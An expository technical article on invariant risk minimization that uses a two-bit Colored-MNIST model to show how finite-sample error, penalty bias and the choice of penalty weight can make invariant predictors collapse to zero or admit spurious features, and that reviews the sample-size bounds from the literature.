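# Why invariant predictors can fail to look invariant in finite samples

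## Invariant prediction across environments and how it is learned

Invariant prediction, an approach in statistics and machine learning, aims to build predictors that keep working when the source of the data changes. Ordinary training searches for the predictor with the lowest average error on a collection of labelled examples. This is sound if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, but they often come from elsewhere, such as another hospital, a later year or a different camera. Invariant methods use training data from several sources and search for a relation between inputs and outcome that is the same in all of them, on the reasoning that such a relation is more likely to hold in a new one.

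### Environments and spurious features

The standard illustration is a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by separating green images from beige ones. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports the results of giving such photographs to a commercial recognition service. The service labelled a cow on an Alpine meadow "cow" with 99% confidence, but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for a cow on a beach.

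Beery and her co-authors also measured the effect by training a classifier on images from ten camera traps (motion-triggered wildlife cameras) in the American Southwest and testing it at those cameras and nine others in the same region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar cameras and 41.04% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar. Larger pretrained models have not removed the problem. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) adapted CLIP, a model trained on paired images and text, to African wildlife photographs. The adapted model was right 84.77% of the time on African data and 16.17% of the time on American data. Some of that drop must come from the change of species between continents, so the comparison within the Southwest is cleaner evidence about backgrounds.

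An *environment* is one source of training data with its own probability distribution over inputs X and outcomes Y. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) gives the examples of ten countries, or of consecutive blocks of time in an economic series. For the cow example, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes two hypothetical countries, one where 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture and one where 90% do. Green predicts "cow" in both, but not equally well, which marks it as a *spurious feature*, an input whose relation to the outcome changes between environments. Shuffling the two countries' pictures into one dataset, which is common practice, removes the information needed to detect that change.

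The aim is low loss in environments that the training data do not include. Write Lₑ(f) for the average loss of a predictor f in environment e. The usual target is the predictor whose worst loss is smallest:

minimize over f: the maximum of Lₑ(f) over all environments e, seen and unseen.

Predicting well in unseen environments requires something to stay the same across environments. Bühlmann assumes that an environment may change the distribution of the inputs but does not act directly on the outcome or change the mechanism that produces it.

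An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows why a stable relation is useful. Let X₁ be random with variance σ², let Y equal X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and let X₂ equal Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ is then a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect. A regression of Y on X₁ alone has coefficient 1 whatever σ² is. A regression on both inputs puts weight σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, which is about 0.91 in an environment with σ² = 10 and about 0.95 in one with σ² = 20. Both regressions predict well in those two environments. If someone fixes X₂ at one million in a third environment, the regression on X₁ is unaffected, but the regression on both inputs is wrong by roughly 900,000.

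Invariant prediction works only if the relation between the spurious features and the label differs across the training environments. If they all contain the same share of green pastures, the background has the same relation to the label in every one of them, and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, "a spurious feature can also look invariant." *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a separation parameter that measures how far the environments shift the spurious features. At zero separation, the invariant part of the input can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

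### What counts as invariant

Asking which pixels are stable makes little sense for photographs, so the definition uses a *representation* φ, a function that turns the raw input X into features z = φ(X). A final predictor w then maps those features to a prediction, so the whole predictor is f(x) = w(φ(x)). For cows and camels, φ might keep the animal's shape and drop the background.

A representation φ is *invariant* over a set of environments if a single w, chosen from all functions of the features, minimizes the loss in every environment. The resulting predictor w(φ(x)) is an *invariant predictor*.

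For the two most common loss functions the definition comes down to a condition that is easier to picture. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, set out the proof. All inputs with the same feature value z receive the same prediction w(z), so the best choice of w(z) in environment e depends only on the examples there that have φ(X) = z. Under the square loss, ½(prediction − Y)², the best choice is their average outcome, Eₑ[Y | φ(X) = z]. A single w can be best in two environments only if these averages agree. Conversely, if they agree, the common average is a w that is best in both. The condition is therefore

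E[Y | φ(X) = z] is the same in every environment, for every value z that the environments share.

Under the logistic loss, with outcomes coded −1 and +1, two environments also have the same optimal prediction at z exactly when they have the same average outcome at z. If that average is m, the optimal prediction is log((1 + m)/(1 − m)), which is different for each value of m.

The invariance condition compares environments only at values of z that occur in both, so environments whose features never overlap satisfy it automatically. It also does not require equal losses. If the outcome is noisier in one hospital than in another, the same predictor can be the best in both and still have a higher loss in the noisier hospital.

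### From ERM to IRMv1

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). With several environments of equal size it amounts to

ERM: minimize over f the sum of Lₑ(f) over the training environments.

Nothing in this sum distinguishes a stable relation from an unstable one. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, keeps the sum and restricts the search to invariant predictors:

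IRM: minimize over φ and w the sum of Lₑ(w∘φ), subject to w being the best final predictor on φ in every training environment.

Each constraint contains its own minimization over all possible functions w, and must hold for a φ that changes during the search. This is too hard to solve directly for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore restricted w to linear functions, then showed that a single number can replace a linear function of many features. The resulting method, *scalar IRM*, requires only that multiplying all the predictor's outputs by a constant would not improve it in any environment.

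That requirement becomes a zero-gradient condition in a few steps. Suppose the predictor is f = w\*·φ\* for some number w\*. Fold the number into the representation by setting φ = w\*·φ\*, so that f = 1·φ. Scalar invariance now means that w = 1 minimizes Lₑ(w·φ) in each environment. As a function of the single number w, the loss is convex and smooth for both the square and the logistic loss, and a smooth convex curve has its minimum exactly where its slope is zero. Hence:

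Scalar IRM: minimize over φ the sum of Lₑ(φ), subject to (d/dw) Lₑ(w·φ) = 0 at w = 1, in every training environment.

For the square loss, the slope at w = 1 is Eₑ[(φ(X) − Y)·φ(X)], so the constraint becomes Eₑ[φ(X)²] = Eₑ[φ(X)·Y]. This is one equation per environment, instead of one condition per feature value. The *zero predictor*, which outputs zero for every input, always satisfies the equation because both sides are zero, so it is invariant even though it is useless for predicting Y.

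The practical algorithm, *IRMv1*, turns the constraint into a penalty:

IRMv1: minimize over φ the sum of Lₑ(φ) + λ·[(d/dw) Lₑ(w·φ) at w = 1]².

The penalty weight λ sets how heavily IRMv1 penalizes a non-zero slope. IRMv1 is ERM at λ = 0 and approaches scalar IRM as λ goes to infinity. Intermediate values compromise between the two, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ.

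Some years earlier, *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) applied the same idea using hypothesis tests. Its method, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), tests each set of input variables for invariance and keeps the variables common to all the sets that pass. ICP needs each input to be a meaningful variable in its own right. Pixels don't meet this requirement, and IRM was partly an attempt to get around it.

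### Colored-MNIST and the two-bit model

Arjovsky and colleagues tried IRMv1 on *Colored-MNIST*, an artificial task they made from a collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They colored each image red or green to match its resulting label, but gave a fraction of the images the wrong color. That fraction was 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Color therefore predicts the label better than the digit does during training, but usually predicts the wrong label at test time.

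ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training but only 17.1% in the test environment, far below guessing. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. The expected accuracy of a predictor that ignores color is at most 75% because of the flipped labels, and a network given only the grayscale images reached 73.0% at test. The IRMv1 result is somewhat optimistic, though. Kamath and colleagues point out that its settings came from a search for the network with the best accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment, which would not be available in practice.

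Kamath and colleagues reduced the task to two bits so that they could solve it exactly. The outcome Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The input X₁ stands for the digit and disagrees with Y with probability α in every environment. The input X₂ stands for the color and disagrees with Y with probability β, which varies between environments. The two disagreements are independent given Y.

In an example with α = 0.25, β is 0.1 in the first training environment and 0.2 in the second. When X₁ = 1, the average of Y is 1 − 2α = 0.5 in both environments, so X₁ is a stable feature. When X₂ = 1, the average is 1 − 2β, which is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, so X₂ is not stable. The average also varies when conditioned on both bits. At X₁ = X₂ = 1, it is about 0.93 in the first environment and about 0.85 in the second. The only invariant predictors are the zero predictor and the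 one that outputs 0.5 times X₁, and IRM picks the latter because its loss is lower. ERM uses both bits, as if there were a single environment with β = 0.15.

| Input | ERM prediction | IRM prediction |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = +1, X₂ = +1 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = +1, X₂ = −1 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = −1, X₂ = +1 | 0.308 | −0.5 |
| X₁ = −1, X₂ = −1 | −0.889 | −0.5 |

The sign of the ERM prediction always matches the sign of X₂. In training, this gives ERM a lower square loss, about 0.17 (β = 0.1) and 0.27 (β = 0.2), than the IRM predictor, whose loss is 0.375 in both environments. When β becomes 0.9, the ERM predictor has the wrong sign 90% of the time and its loss rises to 0.985, which is higher than the 0.5 loss from always predicting zero. The IRM predictor's loss stays at 0.375.

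The scalar constraint gives the right answer in this case, which can be checked by hand for predictors that use one bit. For a predictor c·X₁, the equation Eₑ[φ²] = Eₑ[φY] becomes c² = c(1 − 2α), so c is either 0 or 0.5 in every environment. For c·X₂, it becomes c² = c(1 − 2β), whose non-zero solution differs between environments (0.8 and 0.6), so only c = 0 satisfies the constraint in all of them.

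Scalar IRM is a weaker requirement than IRM. Every invariant predictor has zero slope in every environment, but so do some non-invariant predictors that use both bits. With α = 0.1 and training values β = 0.2 and 0.25, Kamath and colleagues found one that has lower training loss than the invariant predictor, so scalar IRM selects it. At β = 0.9 its loss is 0.38, against 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for IRM. They computed these results on exact distributions, so the failure comes from replacing IRM with scalar IRM rather than from sampling error, and more data would not fix it.

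When the environments expose the spurious feature, the method can work well on problems larger than two bits. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used three mechanisms to plant misleading cues in three text-classification tasks, then reversed the cues at test time. IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data. When the two environments were made identical, IRM had no difference to detect and performed like ERM. The main conditions were favourable. For two of the three mechanisms, the cue agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and each task started from at least 70,000 training texts. With that much data, a 20-point difference between environments is hard to mistake for chance.

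### The population and the sample

Every definition so far refers to an environment's *population distribution*, the distribution that generates its data. The averages E[Y | φ(X) = z], the losses Lₑ and the slopes in the scalar constraint are all population quantities. Training uses only the *empirical distribution*, which is formed by a finite sample, and sample averages differ from population averages by chance.

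Suppose each training environment of the two-bit model supplies 50 examples. The digit disagrees with the label at a true rate of 0.25 in both environments, yet the two observed rates differ by 0.1 or more in about three out of ten pairs of samples. The color disagrees with the label at a true rate of 0.1 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, but in about one pair in six, the observed rate is at most 0.02 higher in the second environment, or is lower. A learner who sees only the samples could easily conclude that the digit is the unstable feature and the color the stable one.

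Sampling error can hide a real invariance or suggest a false one. A truly invariant predictor will almost never satisfy an exact equality in a finite sample, so the scalar constraint, taken literally, may leave only the zero predictor. A spurious feature may also look invariant because it happens to have nearly the same relation to the outcome in every sample. A stricter criterion accepts fewer false invariances but rejects more real ones. In their first experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues found that their Colored-MNIST network was not perfectly invariant, especially at extreme outputs, where there were few examples. They suspected that the samples there were too small to estimate the remaining differences between environments.

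## How sampling error removes exact invariance: a worked example

Kamath and colleagues use the two-bit model to show how sampling error affects the exact scalar constraint. In this model, the digit disagrees with the outcome at rate α, and the color disagrees with it at rate β. The three training environments share α = 0.25 and have β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. To imitate samples from these environments, they shift the rates slightly, to (α, β) = (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). Scalar IRM selects the invariant predictor, 0.5·X₁, under the true rates, but only the zero predictor satisfies the constraint under the shifted rates.

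The shifts are no larger than ordinary sampling error. A disagreement rate observed in n examples has a standard error of √(α(1 − α)/n), which is 0.005 for α = 0.25 and n = 7,500, so three samples of that size could easily produce shifts like these. The shifted rates were chosen by hand, though, and real samples would also disturb the symmetry between the two outcomes and the independence of the two disagreements.

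For a predictor that uses only the digit, c·X₁, the non-zero solution of the constraint Eₑ[φ²] = Eₑ[φY] is c = 1 − 2α. With the shifted rates, c is 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no single non-zero c works in all three environments. A predictor that also uses the color has a second number to adjust, and we still need to check whether adjusting it can satisfy the constraint in all three.

### Three ellipses and their common points

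Call a predictor *odd* if reversing the sign of both inputs reverses the sign of the prediction. Two numbers describe an odd predictor: a, its output when both bits are +1, and b, its output when X₁ = +1 and X₂ = −1. The two bits agree with each other with probability

p = (1 − α)(1 − β) + αβ,

since they agree when both match Y or both differ from it. The squared output is a² when the bits agree and b² when they differ, so Eₑ[φ²] = p·a² + (1 − p)·b². Adding up the four combinations of matches and mismatches gives Eₑ[φY] = a(1 − α − β) + b(β − α). The scalar constraint in one environment is therefore

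p·a² + (1 − p)·b² = a(1 − α − β) + b(β − α).

With a and b as coordinates, this is the equation of an ellipse through the origin, which is the zero predictor. The table lists the coefficients for the six environments.

| Environment (α, β) | a² (left side) | b² (left side) | a (right side) | b (right side) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.25, 0.1) | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.650 | −0.150 |
| True (0.25, 0.2) | 0.650 | 0.350 | 0.550 | −0.050 |
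| True (0.25, 0.3) | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| Shifted (0.245, 0.105) | 0.701 | 0.299 | 0.650 | −0.140 |
| Shifted (0.255, 0.195) | 0.649 | 0.351 | 0.550 | −0.060 |
| Shifted (0.251, 0.302) | 0.599 | 0.401 | 0.447 | 0.051 |

A predictor satisfies scalar IRM if its point lies on all the ellipses. Setting a = b reduces the equation to a² = a(1 − 2α), which does not depend on β. The ellipses for environments with the same α therefore all pass through the origin and the point a = b = 1 − 2α, which is (0.5, 0.5) here.

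To see whether they share any others, note that the constraint is linear in β once α is fixed. A point can satisfy it at two different values of β only if the part that multiplies β is zero, which means

(a − b)·(1 − (1 − 2α)(a + b)) = 0.

Either a = b, which gives the two points already found, or a + b = 1/(1 − 2α), which equals 2 when α = 0.25. That line does not intersect the ellipses, so the origin and (0.5, 0.5) are the only common points. Two environments are enough to establish this, and the third ellipse passes through the same two points.

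With the shifted rates, the first two ellipses still meet at one point besides the origin, roughly (0.315, 0.478), but the third ellipse doesn't pass through it. Substituting those values into the third equation gives about 0.151 on the left and 0.165 on the right. The three ellipses therefore share only the origin. Away from the origin, the first and third ellipses meet at (0.454, 0.513), and the second and third at (0.546, 0.473), so each pair of environments supports a different non-zero predictor.

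Kamath and colleagues searched only odd predictors, but the result holds without that restriction. If the predictor may take any four values on the four inputs, a nonzero predictor could satisfy the three shifted constraints only if one of two averages of squares were negative, which is impossible. The result also extends from scalar IRM to full IRM. Every invariant predictor satisfies the scalar constraint, so the zero predictor is also the only solution to full IRM's constraints at the shifted rates.

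Arjovsky and colleagues had already described the constraints for linear predictors under the square loss as ellipsoids that all pass through zero, the trivial solution. Each additional environment normally removes one dimension from their intersection. With two adjustable outputs, two environments leave isolated points and a third leaves only the origin, unless a true invariance makes the third surface pass through another point that the first two share. A neural network has far more parameters than there are environments, so it can usually satisfy the sample constraints without outputting zero. That does not make its solution invariant, because a network that fits every training label has zero slope whatever features it uses.

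Collecting more data makes the exact constraint harder to satisfy. The chance that three samples show the same disagreement rate for the digit is about 1 in 100 with 50 examples each and about 1 in 15,000 with 7,500 each. As the samples grow, the observed rates get closer together, but exact ties become rarer because each rate can take more values.

### How far the solution moves with two environments

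With only two environments, the system nearly always still has a non-zero solution. Writing b as a multiple of a turns the two equations into a cubic in that multiple, and a cubic always has a real solution. But the predictor it gives may be a poor estimate of the invariant one. Errors of 0.005 in α moved the first coordinate from 0.5 to about 0.32.

The size of the move follows from linearizing the two equations around (0.5, 0.5). Write α̂₁ and α̂₂ for the observed digit rates. To first order,

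b − a ≈ 2(α̂₁ − α̂₂)/(β₁ − β₂).

The difference b − a is zero for a predictor that ignores the color, so it measures dependence on the color. Errors in the observed β have no first-order effect. For the first two shifted environments, the formula gives 0.2, while the exact value is 0.16. For the first and third, whose β values are twice as far apart, it gives 0.06, which matches the exact value.

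The gap in β is in the denominator because it distinguishes the two ellipses. When β is almost the same in both environments, the ellipses nearly coincide, and a slight shift in either one moves their crossing point a long way. Halving the gap doubles the error and, because the standard error of α̂₁ − α̂₂ shrinks only as 1/√n, quadruples the sample needed for a given accuracy. At a gap of 0.1, reducing the standard error of b − a to 0.05 takes about 60,000 examples per environment, even though the model has only two binary inputs.

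The direction of the error is random. The predictor (0.315, 0.478) is more confident when the color contradicts the digit, which happens to help when the color reverses. At β = 0.9 its square loss is 0.33, better than the invariant predictor's 0.375. If the two errors were swapped, so that the observed α was 0.255 in the first environment and 0.245 in the second, the crossing point would be (0.65, 0.43). That predictor favors the color, and its loss at β = 0.9 is 0.45.

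### The penalty charges for noise

IRMv1's penalty should be small when the constraint is only slightly violated. Penalties are still the usual way to handle the problem. For instance, *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) starts with an invariance condition that requires estimated averages to be equal across environments, then relaxes it to a penalty whose weight controls the tradeoff between invariance and risk.

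For the true invariant predictor, φ = 0.5·X₁, the slope in a sample is the average of φ² − φY. The first term is always 0.25, and the second averages 0.5·(1 − 2α̂), where α̂ is the digit's disagreement rate in the sample. The slope is therefore α̂ − 0.25, the sampling error in that rate. It averages zero over repeated samples, but its square averages 0.1875/n, the variance of α̂.

The same bias affects any squared average of noisy gradients. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), a paper on training two neural networks against each other, proves in general that the expected square of a sample's average gradient equals the square of the true gradient plus the variance of a single example's gradient divided by the number of examples. The zero predictor's gradient is zero on every example, so it has no variance and the predictor's penalty is zero in any sample.

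The zero predictor does pay in the ordinary loss, which is 0.5 per environment against 0.375 for the invariant predictor. On average, it therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective when

λ·0.1875/n > 0.125, that is, when λ > 2n/3.

The number of environments cancels because each contributes the same loss difference and average penalty. At n = 7,500, the average crossing is at λ = 5,000.

In the shifted environments, the slopes of 0.5·X₁ are −0.005, 0.005 and 0.001, and their squares sum to 0.000051. The losses of 0.5·X₁ are 0.370, 0.380 and 0.376, which sum to 1.126, while the zero predictor's losses sum to 1.5. Dividing the difference of 0.374 by 0.000051 gives a crossing at λ ≈ 7,300. This is higher than 5,000 mainly because the third slope is smaller than a typical sample of 7,500 would produce.

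These thresholds come from comparing the zero predictor with one fixed competitor. IRMv1 minimizes over all predictors, so it can adjust a and b to reduce the slopes measured in its sample. The crossing at 7,300 is therefore a lower bound on where the collapse occurs. Minimizing over all odd predictors puts the collapse at about λ = 9,700. The best predictor is about (0.46, 0.51) just below that value, still close to the invariant one, and almost exactly zero just above it. This agrees with the abrupt jump that Kamath and colleagues plotted for the same environments.

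The solution jumps instead of shrinking gradually because the penalty has two low points. For c·X₁ on the true distribution, the squared slope is c²(c − 0.5)², which is zero at c = 0 and c = 0.5 and rises to about 0.004 halfway between them. With λ = 9,700, the penalty at that halfway point adds about 38 per environment to the objective, while the two predictors differ in loss by only 0.125. As λ grows, the objective at the low point near 0.5 gradually rises until it is higher than at the one near zero.

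The hump also means that gradient-based training may not find the best solution. In the shifted environments, a local minimum remains near (0.45, 0.51) however large λ becomes, so a run that starts near it can stay there even after the global minimum has moved to zero. A run that starts with very small outputs can also get stuck near zero at a λ where the invariant predictor is better. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that the objective is non-convex and sensitive to initialization.

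Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, found related behaviour in a different setting. They expanded the objectives of several invariance methods around a model that ignores a given feature, and predicted how strongly each method would suppress that feature as its penalty weight increased. For IRM, the expansion has a positive fourth-order term, a negative sixth-order term and a positive eighth-order term, corresponding to a penalty that rises, falls and rises again. They predicted that IRM's solutions could change direction as the penalty weight grew and drop sharply when it was large, and IRM's path was non-monotonic in their simulations. Across the methods they tested, damage to the stable features began at smaller penalty weights with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192. This fits the arithmetic above, although comparing two sample sizes in an artificial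 model cannot establish that the critical λ is proportional to n.

### Mini-batches and unbiased penalties

Networks usually train on *mini-batches*, small random subsets of the data, and this can make the bias much larger. If the algorithm squares the slope of each mini-batch, the bias depends on the batch size B instead of n. The average penalty for the true invariant predictor is then λ·0.1875/B, and the zero predictor has a lower total loss once λ exceeds 2B/3. With batches of 64 examples, that threshold is only about 43, however large the full dataset is.

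Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the slopes of two random mini-batches from the same environment. The errors in the two slopes are independent, so they cancel on average. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* (2026), a paper on recovering a distribution from distorted measurements, recommends the same remedy for its own squared-gradient loss, with the batch split into disjoint parts. *The Numerics of GANs* describes another correction, which subtracts an estimate of the variance from the squared gradient.

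The variance correction would change the outcome of the worked example. If each shifted environment stands for 7,500 examples, the estimated bias across the three environments is about 0.000075, which is more than the measured penalty of 0.000051. Subtracting it gives the invariant predictor a slightly negative penalty, so the zero predictor no longer overtakes it at any λ.

The correction removes the bias but not the noise. For the true invariant predictor, the corrected penalty in one environment has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.27/n, larger than the subtracted 0.19/n. In samples where the penalty is still positive, a large enough λ will still favour the zero predictor. In samples where it is negative, a large λ will favour whichever predictor has the most negative estimate by chance. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* suggests cutting off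 negative values to stabilize training, although this brings back some bias.

### How fast the penalty weight can grow

A small λ doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the color in the predictor. On the true three environments, ERM gives (0.85, −0.14). At λ = 1,000, IRMv1 gives about (0.55, 0.48), and for larger λ the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 by roughly 54/λ. This error remains even with unlimited data, because at any finite λ, some violation of invariance lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty term.

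The result therefore depends on whether n or λ goes to infinity first. If n grows first, with λ fixed, the sample objective approaches the population objective, and letting λ grow afterwards leads to the invariant predictor in this example. If λ grows first, with n fixed, IRMv1 approaches scalar IRM on the sample, where the best solution is the zero predictor. Only the first order gives the intended answer, but a finite dataset doesn't allow n to go to infinity before λ is chosen.

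Kamath and colleagues conclude that λ has to grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, which we can estimate from the two-bit example. The error from too small a λ shrinks as 1/λ, and the penalty from sampling noise grows as λ/n. Both go to zero if λ increases without limit but more slowly than n, for example as √n. The collapse point is higher by some factor because the minimizer can adjust to the sample, but it is still proportional to n.

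At n = 7,500 the usable range of λ is fairly narrow. A λ of 100 is too small to remove the color, 1,000 nearly removes it, and 10,000 is past the collapse in the shifted environments. The limits of the range depend on the noise in the labels, the gap in β and how much the invariant predictor improves on zero, none of which a practitioner knows in advance. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) analyses an explicit slack ε in the constraint, which involves the same trade-off. The slack must be large enough to admit the true invariant predictor and small enough to exclude others.

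More careful optimization does not help with this trade-off. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, point out that the penalty method satisfies its constraint exactly only as the penalty weight goes to infinity, which makes training slow and unstable. They instead use an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique that adds a correction term and can satisfy the constraint exactly at a moderate weight. This helps when the constraint is the right one. On the shifted rates, however, the exact constraint excludes every useful predictor, so enforcing it more accurately is counterproductive.

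### A failure that more data does not fix

The ellipses also explain why scalar IRM selects a non-invariant predictor on the exact distributions with α = 0.1 and training values β = 0.2 and 0.25. Their common points must satisfy either a = b or a + b = 1/(1 − 2α). At α = 0.1, the second condition is the line a + b = 1.25, which crosses the ellipses at (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956). This gives four common points instead of the two at α = 0.25, where no common point satisfied the second condition. Scalar IRM chooses the one with the lowest training loss, which is (0.956, 0.294).

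| Predictor | Outputs (a, b) | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Scalar IRM | (0.956, 0.294) | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| ERM | (0.938, 0.446) | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |

The ERM loss of 0.304 at β = 0.9, recomputed from the pooled training distribution, is slightly higher than the 0.28 that Kamath and colleagues give. Scalar IRM's error is in the size of its predictions. All three predictors give outputs with the same sign as X₁ on every input, so they would be equally accurate as classifiers.

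More examples cannot remove the extra solutions, because the sample ellipses converge to population ellipses that also meet at the wrong points. More environments with α = 0.1 cannot remove them either, because these solutions satisfy the constraint at every value of β. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) restates the consequence for IRMv1, which also favors such predictors whenever their loss is lower.

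The extra points exist only when α is below about 0.146, so they do not affect the two-bit form of Colored-MNIST, which has label noise of 0.25. Values of α just above the threshold are still risky in finite samples because the ellipses cross at a very shallow angle. The factor in the formula for b − a rises from 2 at α = 0.25 to 70 at α = 0.15, where tiny errors in the observed α can therefore move the solution a long way.

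Huh and Baidya found the same pattern in a linear regression with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. The predictors satisfying the scalar constraint formed an ellipse in each environment. The two ellipses met at the zero predictor, the invariant predictor and two non-invariant predictors, one of which had a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. They attribute the failure to the fact that the constraint sets Eₑ[φ²] equal to Eₑ[φY] within each environment but lets both values change between environments.

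Their alternative, *MRI-v1*, requires Eₑ[φY] to be the same in all environments, assuming that the outcomes are equally balanced in each. In the two-bit model, this means a = b. That leaves only multiples of X₁, and the one with the lowest loss is the invariant predictor, both at α = 0.1 and at α = 0.25. With the shifted rates, however, matching the first two environments requires b = 1.25a, and matching the second and third requires b ≈ 0.93a, so the only solution is again a = b = 0.

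## How many samples approximate invariance needs

If sampling error makes exact invariance impossible to satisfy, the natural remedy is to accept predictors that are approximately invariant. In the standard theory, we allow a fixed amount of violation, the *slack* ε, and work out how many examples we need before a small measured violation is good evidence that the true violation is small.

### Invariance up to a slack

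Ahuja, Wang and colleagues analysed IRM in this way in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. Suppose a fraction πₑ of the data comes from environment e. Their problem is

minimize over φ: R(φ) = Σₑ πₑ·Lₑ(φ)

subject to: P(φ) = Σₑ πₑ·[(d/dw) Lₑ(w·φ) at w = 1]² ≤ ε.

R is the average loss and P is the average squared slope, essentially the quantity that IRMv1 multiplies by λ. A predictor with P(φ) ≤ ε is *ε-approximately invariant*, and at ε = 0 the problem reduces to scalar IRM. The empirical version replaces R and P with estimates from the sample. Because P is an average, a small ε can still allow a large violation in one environment. With ten equally common environments and ε = 0.01, the slope in one can reach about 0.32 if it is zero in the other nine.

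In the two-bit model, ε has to be very small to exclude the ERM predictor. With α = 0.25 and training values β = 0.1 and 0.2, the ERM predictor has a slope of about −0.042 in one environment and 0.042 in the other, so its P is only 0.0018. With ε = 0.01, the constraint would admit the ERM predictor and leave the solution unchanged.

With a smaller slack, the predictor can still depend on the color. This dependence is measured by a − b, the difference between the outputs when the bits agree and when they differ. Subtracting one environment's slope from the other's shows that, with a slack of ε, a − b can reach about 4√ε/(β₂ − β₁). Here that is 40√ε, or roughly 0.4 at ε = 0.0001 and 0.04 at ε = 0.000001.

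ε cannot be arbitrarily small either, because the invariant predictor's measured penalty is not zero. If the penalty is the plain squared slope of the sample, ε must be about 0.56/n to admit the invariant predictor in 95% of samples, where n is the number of examples per environment. At n = 7,500, ε is about 0.000075, which lets a − b reach about 0.35. Reducing a − b to 0.05 takes about 360,000 examples per environment.

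### Estimating a squared average

The average loss is easy to analyse because it is a mean of independent terms, one per example. The penalty is a sum of squared means, which has the upward bias described in the previous section and does not split into independent terms.

The supplement to *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* solves both problems by multiplying independent slopes, as Arjovsky and colleagues did with mini-batches. The estimator pairs up the examples in each environment, multiplies the two slopes in each pair and averages the products. The products are bounded and independent, and each has the right expectation, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average is likely to be from that expectation.

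Pairing single examples is convenient for proofs but adds a lot of noise. In the two-bit model with 7,500 examples in each of two environments, the paired estimate of the invariant predictor's penalty has a standard deviation of about 0.0022, which is larger than the ERM predictor's penalty of 0.0018. Averaging the slopes over each half of an environment's data and multiplying the two averages also gives an unbiased estimate, with a standard deviation of about 0.000035.

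### Three sample-size results for IRM

The propositions in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* concern a finite set of H candidate predictors. B bounds the loss on any example, and G bounds the slope of that loss. δ is the failure probability, and |D| is the total number of examples.

Proposition 2 makes no assumption about how the environments are related. It compares the empirical solution with the best predictor that truly satisfies the slack constraint. With probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical solution satisfies the true constraint and has an average loss within ν of the best, provided that

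|D| > max{16G⁴/κ², 8B²/ν²}·log(4H/δ).

The *separation* κ is the smallest distance between ε and any candidate's true penalty. If every estimated penalty is within κ/2 of its true value, each estimate is on the same side of ε as the true penalty, so the same predictors count as approximately invariant in the sample and in the population.

This makes the required sample size depend on where ε happens to fall among the candidates' penalties. Suppose 1,000 candidates have penalties spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any ε in that range is then within about 0.0005 of some candidate's penalty, and with G = 1 and δ = 0.05 the bound is about 720 million examples. In a continuous family of predictors, some penalties usually equal ε exactly, so κ is zero and the bound is infinite. A user also cannot calculate κ, because it depends on the true penalties.

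Proposition 4 covers *covariate shift*, where the distribution of the inputs changes between environments but E[Y | X = x] does not. The best predictor from all the inputs is then invariant, and both ERM and IRM find it with enough data. ERM comes within ν of its loss once |D| exceeds (8B²/ν²)·log(2H/δ). IRM needs

|D| > max{(8B²/ν²)·log(4H/δ), (16G⁴/ε²)·log(4/δ)}.

The last term contains log(2/δ) in the proposition but log(4/δ) in its proof. It does not contain H because the penalty estimates only need to let the best predictor pass. It doesn't matter which of the others pass, since their losses are higher anyway. With B = G = 1, ν = ε = 0.01, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the bounds are about 850,000 examples for ERM and 900,000 for IRM. Under covariate shift, then, the invariance constraint raises the bound slightly and brings no benefit.

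Proposition 5 deals with the case IRM was designed for. The outcome is a linear function of hidden stable features plus noise, and the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and others that may be correlated with the noise. ERM uses the unstable features however much data it has. Ahuja and co-authors run the empirical problem with slack ε/2 and conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance between the learned coefficients and the invariant ones is at most ε if

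|D| > (16G⁴/ε²)·log(2H/δ).

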